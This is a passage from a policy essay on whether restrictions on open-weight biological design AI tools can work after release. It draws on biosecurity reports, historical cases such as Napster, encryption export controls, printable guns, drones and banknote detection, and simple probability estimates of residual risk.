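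Existing law offers little help with design tools. Manlangit and colleagues mapped 18 American and British policy instruments against protein design tools and found that most apply downstream of the models. Their list, made at a hackathon, may be incomplete. If it is roughly right, a government that wanted to regulate the tools after an attack would have to write new rules quickly. Testing a tool directly can be dangerous, and GovAI adds that it would probably cost too much. Officials drafting emergency rules would therefore struggle to separate dangerous tools from harmless ones, and might well ban too much.

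New rules also have to last, and a restriction that depends on an executive order may not outlast the administration that issued it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (2025) recounts what happened to an American framework that required federally funded buyers of synthetic DNA to use suppliers who followed its screening rules. The government revised the framework in September 2024 and rescinded it in January 2025, about three months before the parts affecting suppliers were due to take effect. In May 2025, a new executive order called for a revised or replacement framework within 90 days. This history did not involve a disaster, however, and a Congress frightened by one might pass a more durable law.

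Even a lasting and well-drafted ban could have little effect on people who already had the weights and planned to misuse them, because they would have little reason to delete their copies. The ban would work better against people who had not yet downloaded the tool, though how well would depend on whether they could still find a copy elsewhere. If an attack made headlines, they would also learn from the coverage what to look for.

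## The case for open tools and controls on laboratory work

If a ban does little about the copies people already have, governments may be wrong to focus on the models at all. Some people think so because they are certain that restrictions would damage science and consider the danger from biological design tools unproven. Others take the danger seriously but would rather control the laboratory work that turns a design into an organism. Those controls can still hinder an attacker who has already downloaded the model.

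### Marginal risk

The sceptics usually argue in terms of marginal risk, the risk a tool adds beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose an open language model gives accurate answers about a virus that could cause a pandemic. If the same information is already on the internet, the model's marginal risk may be close to zero, even if its answers look alarming. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) uses this example to show how researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. According to the paper, anyone who claims that open models are dangerous should name a specific threat, describe how serious it already is and what defences exist, and show what open models add.

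Comparing chatbot users with people who have only the internet can change an experiment's result. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews early experiments on whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. In the first, students without scientific training used chatbots, and the experimenters concluded that the models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But they had not tested what similar students could do with a search engine. RAND later gave some of its 45 participants a chatbot and the internet, and the others only the internet. The groups with a chatbot did not produce plans that scored significantly higher.

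Peppin and colleagues also looked at biological design tools and concluded that current ones pose no immediate risk. They knew of no case in which someone had used one to cause real harm. Drug researchers get worse results from AlphaFold's predicted structures than from ones measured in experiments, which suggests that attackers would have trouble relying on such predictions too. Using the tools well also takes expertise and equipment, so Peppin and colleagues expected the risk to come mainly from states and other sophisticated users.

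This conclusion is weaker for design tools than for chatbots. The review cites experiments with a comparison group for chatbots but none for design tools, so for design tools "no immediate risk" mostly means that nobody has demonstrated one. The review also rates the barriers to four kinds of work with pathogens, three as "medium" and only one as "high". Peppin and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on models built for biology instead of all general-purpose models, which makes their work harder to cite in favor of leaving design tools alone.

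Assessing tools by their marginal risk can also hide a large total risk. If ten open tools can do the same dangerous task, each has a marginal risk close to zero, because an attacker could use one of the other nine. Banning only one would achieve almost nothing, though the ten together may have added a lot of risk. A similar problem can arise before release. If each new tool is only slightly more capable than the last, a regulator who compares each one with what is already public may approve them all, even though together they increase risk substantially.

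### What restrictions would cost science

Some of the most concrete evidence on the drawbacks of managed access comes from NTI, which favours it. NTI staff interviewed six developers and funders who had tried or considered managed access, then 15 other people. The interviewees described several kinds of drawback.

Scientists test one another's work partly by running and modifying the same model. Outsiders can query a hosted model, but they usually cannot examine its weights. Most scientific journals also expect authors to share their data and tools openly. One American national laboratory told NTI that it had very few places to publish results from an epidemic model it keeps closed. A hosting platform could reduce this problem by giving peer reviewers full access.

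A host that checks users will probably look for an institutional email address, publications or a grant. NTI's interviewees warned that such checks favour established, well-funded institutions over newer ones, particularly in the Global South. Some foreign scientists might struggle to take part if an American government body ran the platform. One interviewee said that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

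However, publishing the weights doesn't give everyone equal access either. People need suitable hardware and some technical skill to run a downloaded model, and NTI argues that a well-designed hosted service could reach more users. A biologist who cannot program may find a web page more useful than downloaded weights. Restricting the weights is most likely to hurt skilled researchers at little-known institutions who want to adapt a model to a local disease but cannot easily prove their credentials.

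Tools that predict how deadly an emerging virus is or how easily it spreads are among those that most worry biosecurity experts, but they are also useful for making vaccines. An international organisation that funds vaccine development told NTI that it expects to have to vet users from all over the world. Export controls may also make some of its models and databases harder to share. Delays from vetting or export controls would matter most during an outbreak.

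How much the rules would hinder medicine depends on how narrow they are. NTI would require no checks for a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with a small molecule, a common task in drug discovery. But it gives a "medium" risk rating to a model that redesigns a gene therapy virus to evade a patient's existing immunity. A developer could share that model's weights only with verified users who had a reason to need them.

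A group that hosts its own model has to pay for cloud computing, lawyers to draft licences and staff to check users for as long as the service runs. NTI notes that groups with high staff turnover may struggle to keep the service running, though the national laboratories it interviewed were confident that they could. Requiring groups to host their models might therefore shift development of riskier tools from small university groups to large institutions.

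Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who sits on promotion and tenure committees, thinks NTI missed how managed access could affect researchers' careers. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), he writes that it took years to persuade these committees to value open-source software as well as papers. He expects most of them to give little credit for a model released under managed access. A young researcher who restricted a tool would then have to maintain a service and would get less recognition for it.

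Turner otherwise likes NTI's proposal. His point is a reason to change what universities reward, and it also explains why voluntary restrictions may have little effect in academic laboratories, which he says produce most new models.

Sceptics are right that restrictions would do harm, but calling the harm certain obscures how little anyone knows about its size. NTI's interviews show what kinds of problems to expect, but not how many projects would fail or how long a vaccine would be delayed. The relevant loss is also marginal. It is what scientists could do with the weights but not through a hosted service, though sceptics sometimes count the tool's whole value.

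### Investing in the benefits

Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, object to starting from the risks. They think the phrase "dual-use" encourages policymakers to look for the worst dangers and then try to preserve what benefits they can. They would rather have governments pursue the benefits directly, for example by paying for research on new antibiotics and very rare diseases, where companies have too little incentive to invest. They also support large public data projects, including one to sequence the wildlife on American public lands.

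Little of this conflicts with restricting a few dangerous tools. Lu and Lewis want investment alongside measures against misuse. They suggest that governments develop shared tests for dangerous capabilities so that each developer doesn't have to invent its own. Governments could then require developers to use these tests.

One difficulty with their data projects is that large public datasets help everyone train models, including people who want to rebuild a restricted one. A collection of plant and animal genomes is unlikely to help them much, but the organisers of a broader project would have to decide how to handle pathogen data.

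### Controlling laboratory work instead

Another argument against restricting models would hold even if the risk were large. To keep design tools away from a determined attacker, a government would have to remove the existing models from the internet, along with much of the data and software used to train new ones. That would require extensive censorship and would probably still fail. DNA synthesis machines and other specialised equipment are physical goods, so a government can regulate their sale without deciding what scientists may publish.

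This argument is most convincing for tools that have already spread, because before release a regulator only has to deal with the developer. A restriction can also be useful even if it keeps a tool from only some of the people who would misuse it.

In *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a self-described outsider writing mainly about frontier AI proposes that governments start with mandatory DNA synthesis screening and controls on relevant equipment and hazardous materials. Developers would also invest in safeguards and give defenders early access to powerful models. Broad restrictions on who can use a model would be a last resort, partly because they could concentrate power in a few companies and governments.

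Synthesis screening is older than today's design tools. Edward You worked on the American screening guidance for the FBI. His article *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) traces the guidance to officials' worry that people could order the genes of toxins and pathogens from commercial suppliers. The guidance, published in 2010, was voluntary and asked suppliers to check both the sequence and the customer. He recalls that officials did much less work on customers' intentions than on lists of worrying sequences. That seems unfortunate now, because a check on the customer can work even when a supplier doesn't recognise the sequence.

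Existing controls on laboratories also have large gaps. The Belfer Center notes that American screening rules do not bind the whole private market, and CSET found that research oversight applies mainly to federally funded work. Controlling laboratories instead of models would therefore also require passing and enforcing new rules.

Medical defences avoid much of this problem because they do not require anyone to identify the attacker. Examples include monitoring wastewater for signs of an outbreak and preparing to make vaccines quickly. These would also help against natural pandemics, so the money would not be wasted if the danger from AI turned out to be exaggerated. But they take effect after a pathogen has started to spread, and the Belfer Center considers current outbreak detection too reactive.

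People who build such defences do not always want the models left open. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, describes managed access as "an important foundation" for protecting its own AI system. It plans to add cybersecurity, risk assessments and possibly an automated monitor to flag suspicious use.

### Preventing accidents

Most discussion of AI and biology concerns deliberate attacks. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026) argues that accidents deserve more attention. It distinguishes biosecurity, which aims to prevent misuse, from biosafety, which aims to prevent accidents and other unintended harm.

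Laboratory accidents have long happened in both legitimate research and secret weapons programmes. GovAI expects AI to let more people attempt advanced experiments, which may increase the total number of accidents. It is especially concerned about "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that work with dangerous materials at the edge of the normal safety system. Most mean no harm, but they may have no one trained to notice a dangerous mistake.

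Accident prevention can also make misuse harder. If laboratories have to train their staff, report near misses and keep dangerous materials contained, work outside those rules becomes easier to notice. Tracking materials to prevent theft can also prevent accidents, because it keeps the materials away from untrained people.

GovAI gives priority to four measures:

- a central registry of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology
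- safety checks by insurers, funders and investors
- containment standards for self-driving laboratories, where automated systems run experiments with little human involvement, including rules for when an experiment must stop for review
- biosafety certification as a condition of managed access to high-risk AI models and other controlled tools.

The first three could work even if every relevant model were public. The fourth needs someone who can refuse access, so it won't work for weights people have already downloaded. A secret laboratory would also avoid the registry and would not apply for insurance. GovAI recognises this limit and calls biosafety "not a substitute" for measures aimed at the most catastrophic risks. Its agenda is a good reason to add controls on laboratories, but little reason to drop controls on models.

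### Evidence that goes out of date

Marginal risk changes as the tools improve, so a finding about 2025 models may be weak evidence about 2028 models. Peppin and colleagues accept this. They call harm from AI a future risk and say that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

The field has advanced since their review. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how scientists used the Evo genome models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses. This is a long way from designing a human pathogen, and the review found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new one and showing that it worked. It also reports that AI has so far helped people more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. But the phage experiment makes it harder to dismiss genome design as purely computational.

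SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* (2026) makes a similar point about general-purpose AI. It presents an index that combines scores from several tests of skills such as troubleshooting experiments and writing code for laboratory machines. The scores have risen over successive generations of models. SecureBio wants governments to set up independent testing before a model crosses a dangerous threshold, and to keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default.

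A reader reasonably asked in the comments how anyone could show that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. The rising index is not enough to show this. But sceptics who want proof of marginal risk before any restriction also need to say what evidence short of an attack would convince them, and whether it is likely to be available before developers publish the weights.

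### The exception for open weights

Some people who generally oppose restrictions make an exception for open weights or for biology. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* calls open-weight release the strongest objection to its own approach, because developers cannot undo a release. The author accepts that stricter thresholds before release may be justified if a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe and its safeguards would not survive modification. The author also concedes that physical controls could fail if the route to a weapon became cheap, fast and hard to detect.

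*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) generally favours open models and argues that public debate focuses too much on their risks. But it also says that researchers who build highly specialised biological tools should "responsibly limit access where possible".

These concessions matter more for design tools than for chatbots, because university groups publish so many of them with open weights. They also narrow the disagreement with people who want restrictions before release. Both sides can accept stricter treatment for a few tools and leave the rest alone, so much of the remaining dispute is about which tools need it and who has to prove it. For tools that are already public, even someone who wishes the developer had withheld the weights has good reason to support controls on laboratory work.

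## How consumer technologies were restricted after they spread

Courts and governments have often restricted technologies that millions of people already had, and those attempts show some of what a late restriction can do. Five cases resemble biological design tools in at least one important way: music file-sharing after Napster, strong encryption software, digital files for printable guns, consumer drones, and the banknote detectors in copiers and image software. The first three involve files that anyone can copy, as open weights do. Drones and copiers are physical objects, which a government can stop at the border. The five are not a random sample, so they are better evidence of which kinds of rule work than of how often late rules succeed.

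### Music file-sharing after Napster

Napster, launched in 1999, was a free program that let people copy songs from one another's computers. Songs went directly between users, but searches went through Napster's central index of who was offering which song. Within two years the service had tens of millions of users. When record companies sued, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit noted that as much as 87% of the files on offer might be under copyright. Its ruling in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001) led to an order that Napster block the songs the record companies had identified, and the service shut down that July.

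The order was effective because the program was useless without the index. But it did not affect songs people had already copied, and users soon moved to programs such as Kazaa, Grokster and Morpheus, which worked without a central index. A federal judge found in 2003 that if the companies behind Grokster and Morpheus switched off all their computers, people could go on sharing files with little or no interruption. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that companies were liable if they distributed such software to promote copyright infringement. By then people had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software.

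The record industry also sued about 35,000 individuals between 2003 and 2008. Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues tracked more than 2,000 file sharers for a 2006 article in the *Journal of Law and Economics*. They found that most heavy sharers offered fewer songs after the industry threatened to sue, but that plenty of music remained available.

Legal, cheap access to the same songs probably helped the industry more in the long run. The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that the streaming service Spotify drew people away from piracy as well as from paid downloads. Some people still pirate music, but the industry can survive that as long as enough others pay.

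### Strong encryption software

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so anyone who wanted to export it needed a licence, though Americans could use it freely within the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, and the government had no way to get them back. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

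The export controls on encryption had more effect on commercial products. American companies that wanted to sell browsers abroad generally had to limit the encryption keys to 40 bits, which allows only about a trillion possible keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used a network of university computers to break a message with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Foreign suppliers did not have to follow American rules, and by 1999 a team led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government dropped most of the controls in January 2000, after years of lobbying by software companies and court challenges on free-speech grounds.

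Existing copies of strong encryption software survived and foreign companies supplied new ones, so foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get it. The US export controls mainly affected people who used whatever encryption came with their browser. Many web servers still supported the weakened encryption made for export long after the law changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use a flaw called Logjam to make modern connections use it.

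A delay of several years was still useful to an intelligence agency that wanted to read a lot of ordinary communications. But a rule for biological design tools would be meant to stop a few dangerous users. If they ignored it while ordinary biologists obeyed, it would have most of the drawbacks of a restriction and few of the benefits.

### Files for printable guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for a mostly plastic pistol in May 2013. The State Department told the company to take them down within days. By then people had reportedly downloaded them about 100,000 times, and other websites kept offering them.

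The machines needed to use such files have since become common. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing estimates that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026). American police reported recovering about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes to federal authorities in 2017, and nearly 27,500 in 2023. It is unclear how many of these were printed. Law enforcement officials say that guns assembled from mail-order kits are far more common than printed ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026).

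By late 2026, American states and cities were trying to intervene at almost every step between the design file and the 3D-printed gun. Some measures targeted the files. In February 2026, San Francisco and California's attorney general sued Gatalog, an online library with designs for more than 150 guns and accessories. In May, New York passed a law that makes it a crime to unlawfully possess, sell or distribute blueprints for illegal guns, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com. Thingiverse, one of the largest sites for 3D-printing designs, began to detect and remove gun files automatically after investigators found hundreds of them there, according to *Daring AM*.

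Such measures make the files harder to find, but police need a reason to search a private computer before they can act on the copies on it. Penalties can be severe. A British court sentenced a woman to more than eight years in prison after police found a cache of weapons in her home, including parts for two printed guns.

New York and California have also passed laws intended to make new printers refuse to print gun parts. Software would compare each design with known gun parts before the printer makes it. New York's requirement would start in 2029 at the earliest, and later if a panel of experts decides that the technology isn't ready.

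California's law is more tentative. Governor Newsom signed it on 26 September 2026, but *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) explains that nothing changes for manufacturers unless the standards organisation ASTM International publishes a suitable standard. The state's Department of Justice must then decide whether the standard shows that blocking is feasible. If it does, the department has two years to issue guidance or regulations, and the restriction on sales begins a year after that. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

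Owners of existing printers can keep using them as before, according to TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing*. The blocking software might reject harmless designs, because ordinary tubes and brackets can look like gun parts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes such laws, said there was "no world where the mandated technology actually works as intended". California's legislators evidently had doubts too, since they made the requirement depend on a standard that may never exist.

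Other efforts target materials and parts. San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes plastic filament for 3D printers, in October 2026. A rule from the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) treats some gun kits and unfinished parts as firearms, so they need serial numbers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by 7 votes to 2 in 2025, in a case about whether Congress had authorised it. But in August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that the rule violates the constitutional right to bear arms, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*.

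The judge blocked enforcement of the disputed provisions only against Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) notes that this includes future members, so people may be able to avoid the rule by joining. In September a judge in Delaware ruled against that state's ban on unfinished gun parts. The state asked her to reconsider in October, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling*.

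Most of these measures are too new to judge. But the first printable pistol appeared in 2013, and more than thirteen years later nobody has a working way to recall the files. Many of the newer measures apply to things people have to buy, such as printers, filament and parts.

### Consumer drones

The United States has restricted both how people fly drones and which drones companies can sell. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring hobbyists to register their drones in December 2015, when many people already owned one. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017) because Congress had forbidden the FAA to make new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored the requirement later that year.

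The FAA then required most registered drones to broadcast their identity and location, a system called Remote ID. Owners of older drones could comply by attaching a small transmitter, so the rule applied to existing drones as well as new ones. On 16 March 2024, the FAA stopped making allowances for owners who could not yet comply, according to State Aviation Journal's *FAA Ends Discretionary Enforcement Policy on Drone Remote Identification*.

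The police could not necessarily use the Remote ID signal. In *Drones* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that organisations representing state, local and tribal police said the FAA had not told them how to use it. The GAO adds that some local forces may also lack the equipment to read it.

The FAA (2026) listed fines for 18 operations and action against eight pilots' licences in its summary of enforcement in 2025. The United States has nearly half a million licensed drone pilots, according to DroneXL's *FCC Drone Deadline Is Tomorrow. Fewer Than 3,000 Comments Are In* (2026). So few penalties could mean that nearly everyone follows the rules or that the FAA rarely catches those who don't.

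Restrictions on drone sales came later. Most devices that use radio need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them. In December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones to its Covered List of equipment it considers a threat to national security, so companies can no longer get approval for new foreign models, apart from some exemptions. But shops can still sell models the FCC had already approved, and owners can still fly them (FCC, 2026).

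In July 2026 the FCC went further and proposed ending imports and marketing of previously approved equipment from nine companies. This would still not make it illegal to fly a drone someone already owned, as the lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht stresses in sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). Another proposal would end imports and marketing of foreign "military-grade" drones, including those with thermal cameras. That proposal drew more than 3,800 comments, according to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace* (2026).

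Other rules did take effect. Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has refused new approvals to many devices with electronic components from companies on its list, and its marketing rules have expressly covered online marketplaces. President Trump imposed 100% tariffs on certain drones in August.

The exemptions from the FCC's restrictions on foreign drones have grown. Toy drones, drones cleared by the Pentagon, and drones that count as American-made are exempt, according to Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones*. The last two exemptions have been extended from January 2027 to January 2028. The FCC added more exemptions in November, according to Dreid (2026), *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans*. That same month, the Pentagon opposed requests from two Chinese manufacturers, DJI and Autel, that the FCC reconsider including them in the ban, according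 to Cole (2026), *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban*.

The FCC's permanent rules for previously approved equipment were still pending on 10 November, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Around the same time, Digital Camera World's *DJI drone ban* reported that most of the drones the publication recommends were still on sale in the United States.

The sales ban is mainly about foreign influence and American manufacturing, so it provides little evidence on whether rules made after drones have spread stop owners from misusing the ones they have. It does suggest that banning new supplies of a physical product will eventually reduce the number in use, because drones crash and their batteries wear out. Manufacturers can also add or remove safeguards on drones they have already sold by updating the software. DJI's software once prevented its drones from flying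 in certain restricted areas, but in January 2025 the company switched to warnings in the United States.

### Banknote detection

Colour copiers, and later home scanners and printers, let ordinary people make passable copies of banknotes. In response, a group of central banks developed software that recognises banknotes and prevents the machine or program from copying them. Early in 2004, users of the image editor Photoshop noticed that a new version would not open pictures of money. The group announced the system that March.

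Manufacturers voluntarily built the system into new machines and new versions of software. The central banks made no attempt to find or alter old ones, which people would gradually replace anyway. The banks needed to persuade only a fairly small number of companies, and customers had little reason to object, because very few of them had a legitimate need to copy money.

The effect is hard to measure, because governments were also redesigning their banknotes. Detection did not end digital counterfeiting. According to the US Secret Service, digital equipment produced under 1% of the fake notes passed in the country in 1995 and roughly half in the mid-2000s. But counterfeits remained rare. In 2006 the Treasury estimated that at most about one in 10,000 US notes in circulation was fake.

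A banknote detector that stops only casual counterfeiters can still be worthwhile. Someone who gets past it has to make a convincing note and find someone to accept it, and a few fakes do little harm to an economy.

### Comparing design tools with the five cases

| Technology | What spreads | Who supplies it | Who has it | Works without the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music file-sharing | Songs and free software | A few software companies and millions of sharers | Tens of millions of people | Napster: no. Later programs: mostly yes |
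| Strong encryption | Software | Companies and volunteers in many countries | At first specialists, then nearly everyone online | Yes |
| Printable guns | Design files, used with a printer | Hobbyists and file-sharing sites | Unknown | Yes |
| Consumer drones | Objects | A few large manufacturers, led by DJI | Nearly half a million licensed US pilots, plus hobbyists | Mostly |
| Copiers and image software | Objects and software | A fairly small number of companies | Most offices and many homes | Yes, but people replace or update it |
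| Design tools with open weights | Files | Many groups, often academic, in many countries | Unknown, but probably mostly scientists | Yes |

Design tools with open weights are most like encryption software, because they are files that run without their developers. If a country restricts its own developers, scientists elsewhere may supply the same tools. Old copies also never wear out, so a ban on new ones would not shrink the existing stock the way a ban on new drones would.

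A hosted design tool is more like Napster, because its operator can switch it off. However, its users could then move, as Napster's did, to an alternative that nobody can switch off. Closing hosted tools while leaving similar open ones available might even reduce oversight, because the host would lose its records of who was using the tool and for what.

Users of design tools are easier to govern than most of the people in these five cases. They are fewer, and most of them probably work for universities, companies or government laboratories. The record industry had to sue strangers one at a time, but a university could forbid its staff to use a particular model. A funder could make compliance a condition of its grants, and a journal could refuse papers that relied on a restricted tool. Scientists need jobs, grants and publications, so these institutions could influence nearly all of them without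 searching their computers.

Funders and journals often require or encourage scientists to share models openly, according to *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024), a study for NTI based on interviews with more than 20 experts. A funder that wanted academics to host their tools instead of releasing them would have to change its rules and help with the running costs.

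Carter and colleagues also describe how attached some scientists are to open release. In 2024 the journal *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, without requiring the company to release the code. Scientists could use the model for free on a website for noncommercial research, but many protested. Google DeepMind then promised to release the code and weights. This suggests that protein designers can mobilise quickly. But most people outside biology would not notice if a design tool disappeared, whereas bans on file-sharing or drones affected hobbies that millions of people enjoyed. This is part of why specialised tools may be politically easier to restrict than chatbots.

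Some academics whom Carter and colleagues interviewed saw advantages in keeping a tool closed, such as time to finish their own experiments or the chance to sell it later. Drug companies have long kept their methods secret.

A hosted service would also be a good substitute for most scientists if models became harder to download. Carter and colleagues think many users need only a design tool's outputs, and only a handful of developers need full access. They point to PathogenWatch and Microreact, two open-source tools for analysing and displaying genomic data, which people use almost exclusively through the developers' websites because this is easier than running the software themselves. These aren't design tools, but their use suggests that a convenient hosted service could draw many biologists away from downloads, much as streaming drew people away from piracy.

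The convenience of a hosted service would appeal to people with an honest purpose, but it matters least to the people a restriction is meant to stop. If the service checks its users, someone planning an attack would have good reason to download the tool instead.

### How many people use design tools

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the users of biological design tools. When it awarded the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences said that more than two million people from 190 countries had used AlphaFold2. But many of them may only have looked up a structure in AlphaFold's public database without running the model. AlphaFold is also unusually popular, and the narrower tools that worry biosecurity experts may have far fewer users.

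Download counts would not settle the question either. One scientist may download a model several times, or an automated system may download it every day. A whole laboratory can also share a single download, and people can pass on copies without any website recording it. Carter and colleagues recommend a study of who uses these tools, how they get access and why they choose one method over another.

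Such a study would mainly describe legitimate users, because people with bad intentions are unlikely to answer a survey. The most important number for a late restriction is how many people have a dangerous tool and want to misuse it. That number could be zero for some tools, and there is no obvious way to find out.

GovAI thinks novices lack the skills to use the tools successfully, which probably keeps the number of capable malicious users low. AI agents may change that. Institutions also lose influence over people who leave. A scientist who quits a university can take a copy of the weights, and the university's rules will no longer apply.

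### When a few remaining users are enough

The most important difference between design tools and these consumer technologies is how many people must comply for a restriction to succeed. A rule that persuaded 95% of people to stop pirating music would be a great success for the record industry, but if the same share gave up a design tool that could help cause a pandemic, the remaining 5% might be enough for a catastrophe.

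Suppose five people who want to cause a catastrophe already have a dangerous tool and act independently. If a late restriction has a 95% chance of removing each person's access, the chance that all five lose access is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. That leaves about a 23% chance that at least one person keeps it. If the restriction has only a 50% chance of removing each person's access, the chance that at least one keeps it is about 97%.

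| Malicious holders | Each loses access with 95% probability | Each loses access with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | Almost 100% |

(The figures are the chance that at least one holder keeps the tool.)

Even 95% is probably optimistic for a tool with open weights, since a rule that works on 95% of all users might work on far fewer of the malicious ones. The encryption controls, for example, did little to stop anyone determined to get strong encryption.

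The holders' chances may not be independent, either. If all five rely on the same website for their copies, they may all lose access or all keep it. If the rule has a 95% chance of working on each holder, the chance that at least one keeps the tool is 23% when their outcomes are independent and 5% when they are completely linked, but in that 5% of cases all five keep it. Holders who have already saved the weights to their own computers are closer to the independent case.

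However, a person who keeps a tool may still fail to cause harm with it. Suppose each of the five holders would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe with the tool and no chance without it. With no restriction, the total risk is about 9.6%. A rule that has a 50% chance of removing each person's access reduces the risk to about 4.9%, even though at least one person almost certainly keeps the tool. If the chance of removal is 95%, the risk falls to about 0.5%. So a rule that misses some people can still prevent a lot of harm if most attempts would fail anyway, but much less if nearly anyone who kept the tool could cause a catastrophe.

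## Whether released capabilities fade, or can be rebuilt

A government that cannot recall copies of an old design tool can still restrict the next tool or the data used to build it. How much this helps depends on how much more dangerous the next tool would be than existing ones, and on how long someone else would need to build an equivalent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tools already public create a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and that a more capable successor would raise this to 3%. If a restriction keeps the successor from people who would misuse it for four years, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 3.9% instead of 11.5%. But if the old tools already create a 2.5% annual risk, the same restriction only reduces the four-year risk from 11.5% to 9.6%. So restricting new tools can still reduce the risk much, even when old ones are public, unless the old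 ones are nearly as dangerous.

### Why old models keep their abilities

In some markets a product is only worth having if it beats its rivals. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of algorithmic trading, where a tiny speed advantage can bring outsized profits. A trading program may therefore become worthless once its rivals are faster, even if it works as well as it always did.

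A design tool can lose its customers and still be good enough for an attacker. A model from 2023 that can design a protein to bind to a certain receptor will still be able to do so in 2033, because the receptor will be the same.

An old tool becomes less dangerous if defences improve. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers will use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones, but they are less hopeful about biology. They write that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker one.

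Old research code also tends to stop working as the software around it changes, which might deter casual users. This protection is probably weakening. Teran reports that AI coding agents have made the code of biological tools more accessible, because a user can describe a goal in ordinary language and let the agent write and debug the program.

Specialised tools still beat large general models on some tasks, so a narrow tool may stay useful for years after much larger models appear. However, Teran notes that fine-tuning the general models may close the gap.

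On the other hand, current models perform poorly on viral mutations, so a rule on their successors could still keep a dangerous ability from being released. If a public model never had that ability, there is nothing to recall, and a future model that did have it would be a large step up. Poor performance overall is less reassuring about any particular tool, because a model with poor average results may still do well in some cases.

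### The move to private data

Isomorphic Labs and some other companies already keep their latest models private, so some of the next generation of tools may never become public. Boltz, whose structure predictor Boltz-2 is openly available and widely used, has signed agreements with Pfizer to train models on Pfizer's private data. Teran thinks the Chinese company Alibaba may be switching from open models to closed ones to make more money.

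The large AI companies are restricting their biology models from the start. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, through a programme for trusted users. Government-backed work may also become less open. Teran cites a White House order from November 2025 that requires strict control of outside collaborators' access to data.

If companies keep closing their models, public tools will fall further behind private ones, and a government could influence the best models by dealing with a few companies. That would make a rule for successor models much easier to enforce. But the companies' reasons are mainly commercial, so they could open their models again if their interests changed. Open projects such as Boltz-2 and RFdiffusion3 are also continuing.

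Secrecy also has drawbacks for regulators. Teran warns that outsiders know less about what private models can do, so officials would find it hard to tell how far these models are ahead of public tools. People may also gain access to a private model without permission. When Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to vetted cybersecurity partners in April 2026, reports of unauthorised access appeared within days.

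### The falling cost of rebuilding a model

People who never obtain a restricted model may eventually be able to train their own. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple piece of mathematics. A developer spends an amount of money *i* on computing. The price of hardware determines how many operations that money buys, so *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). The efficiency of the training method then determines how well the resulting model performs, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Combining the two gives

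*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

As hardware gets cheaper and training methods improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

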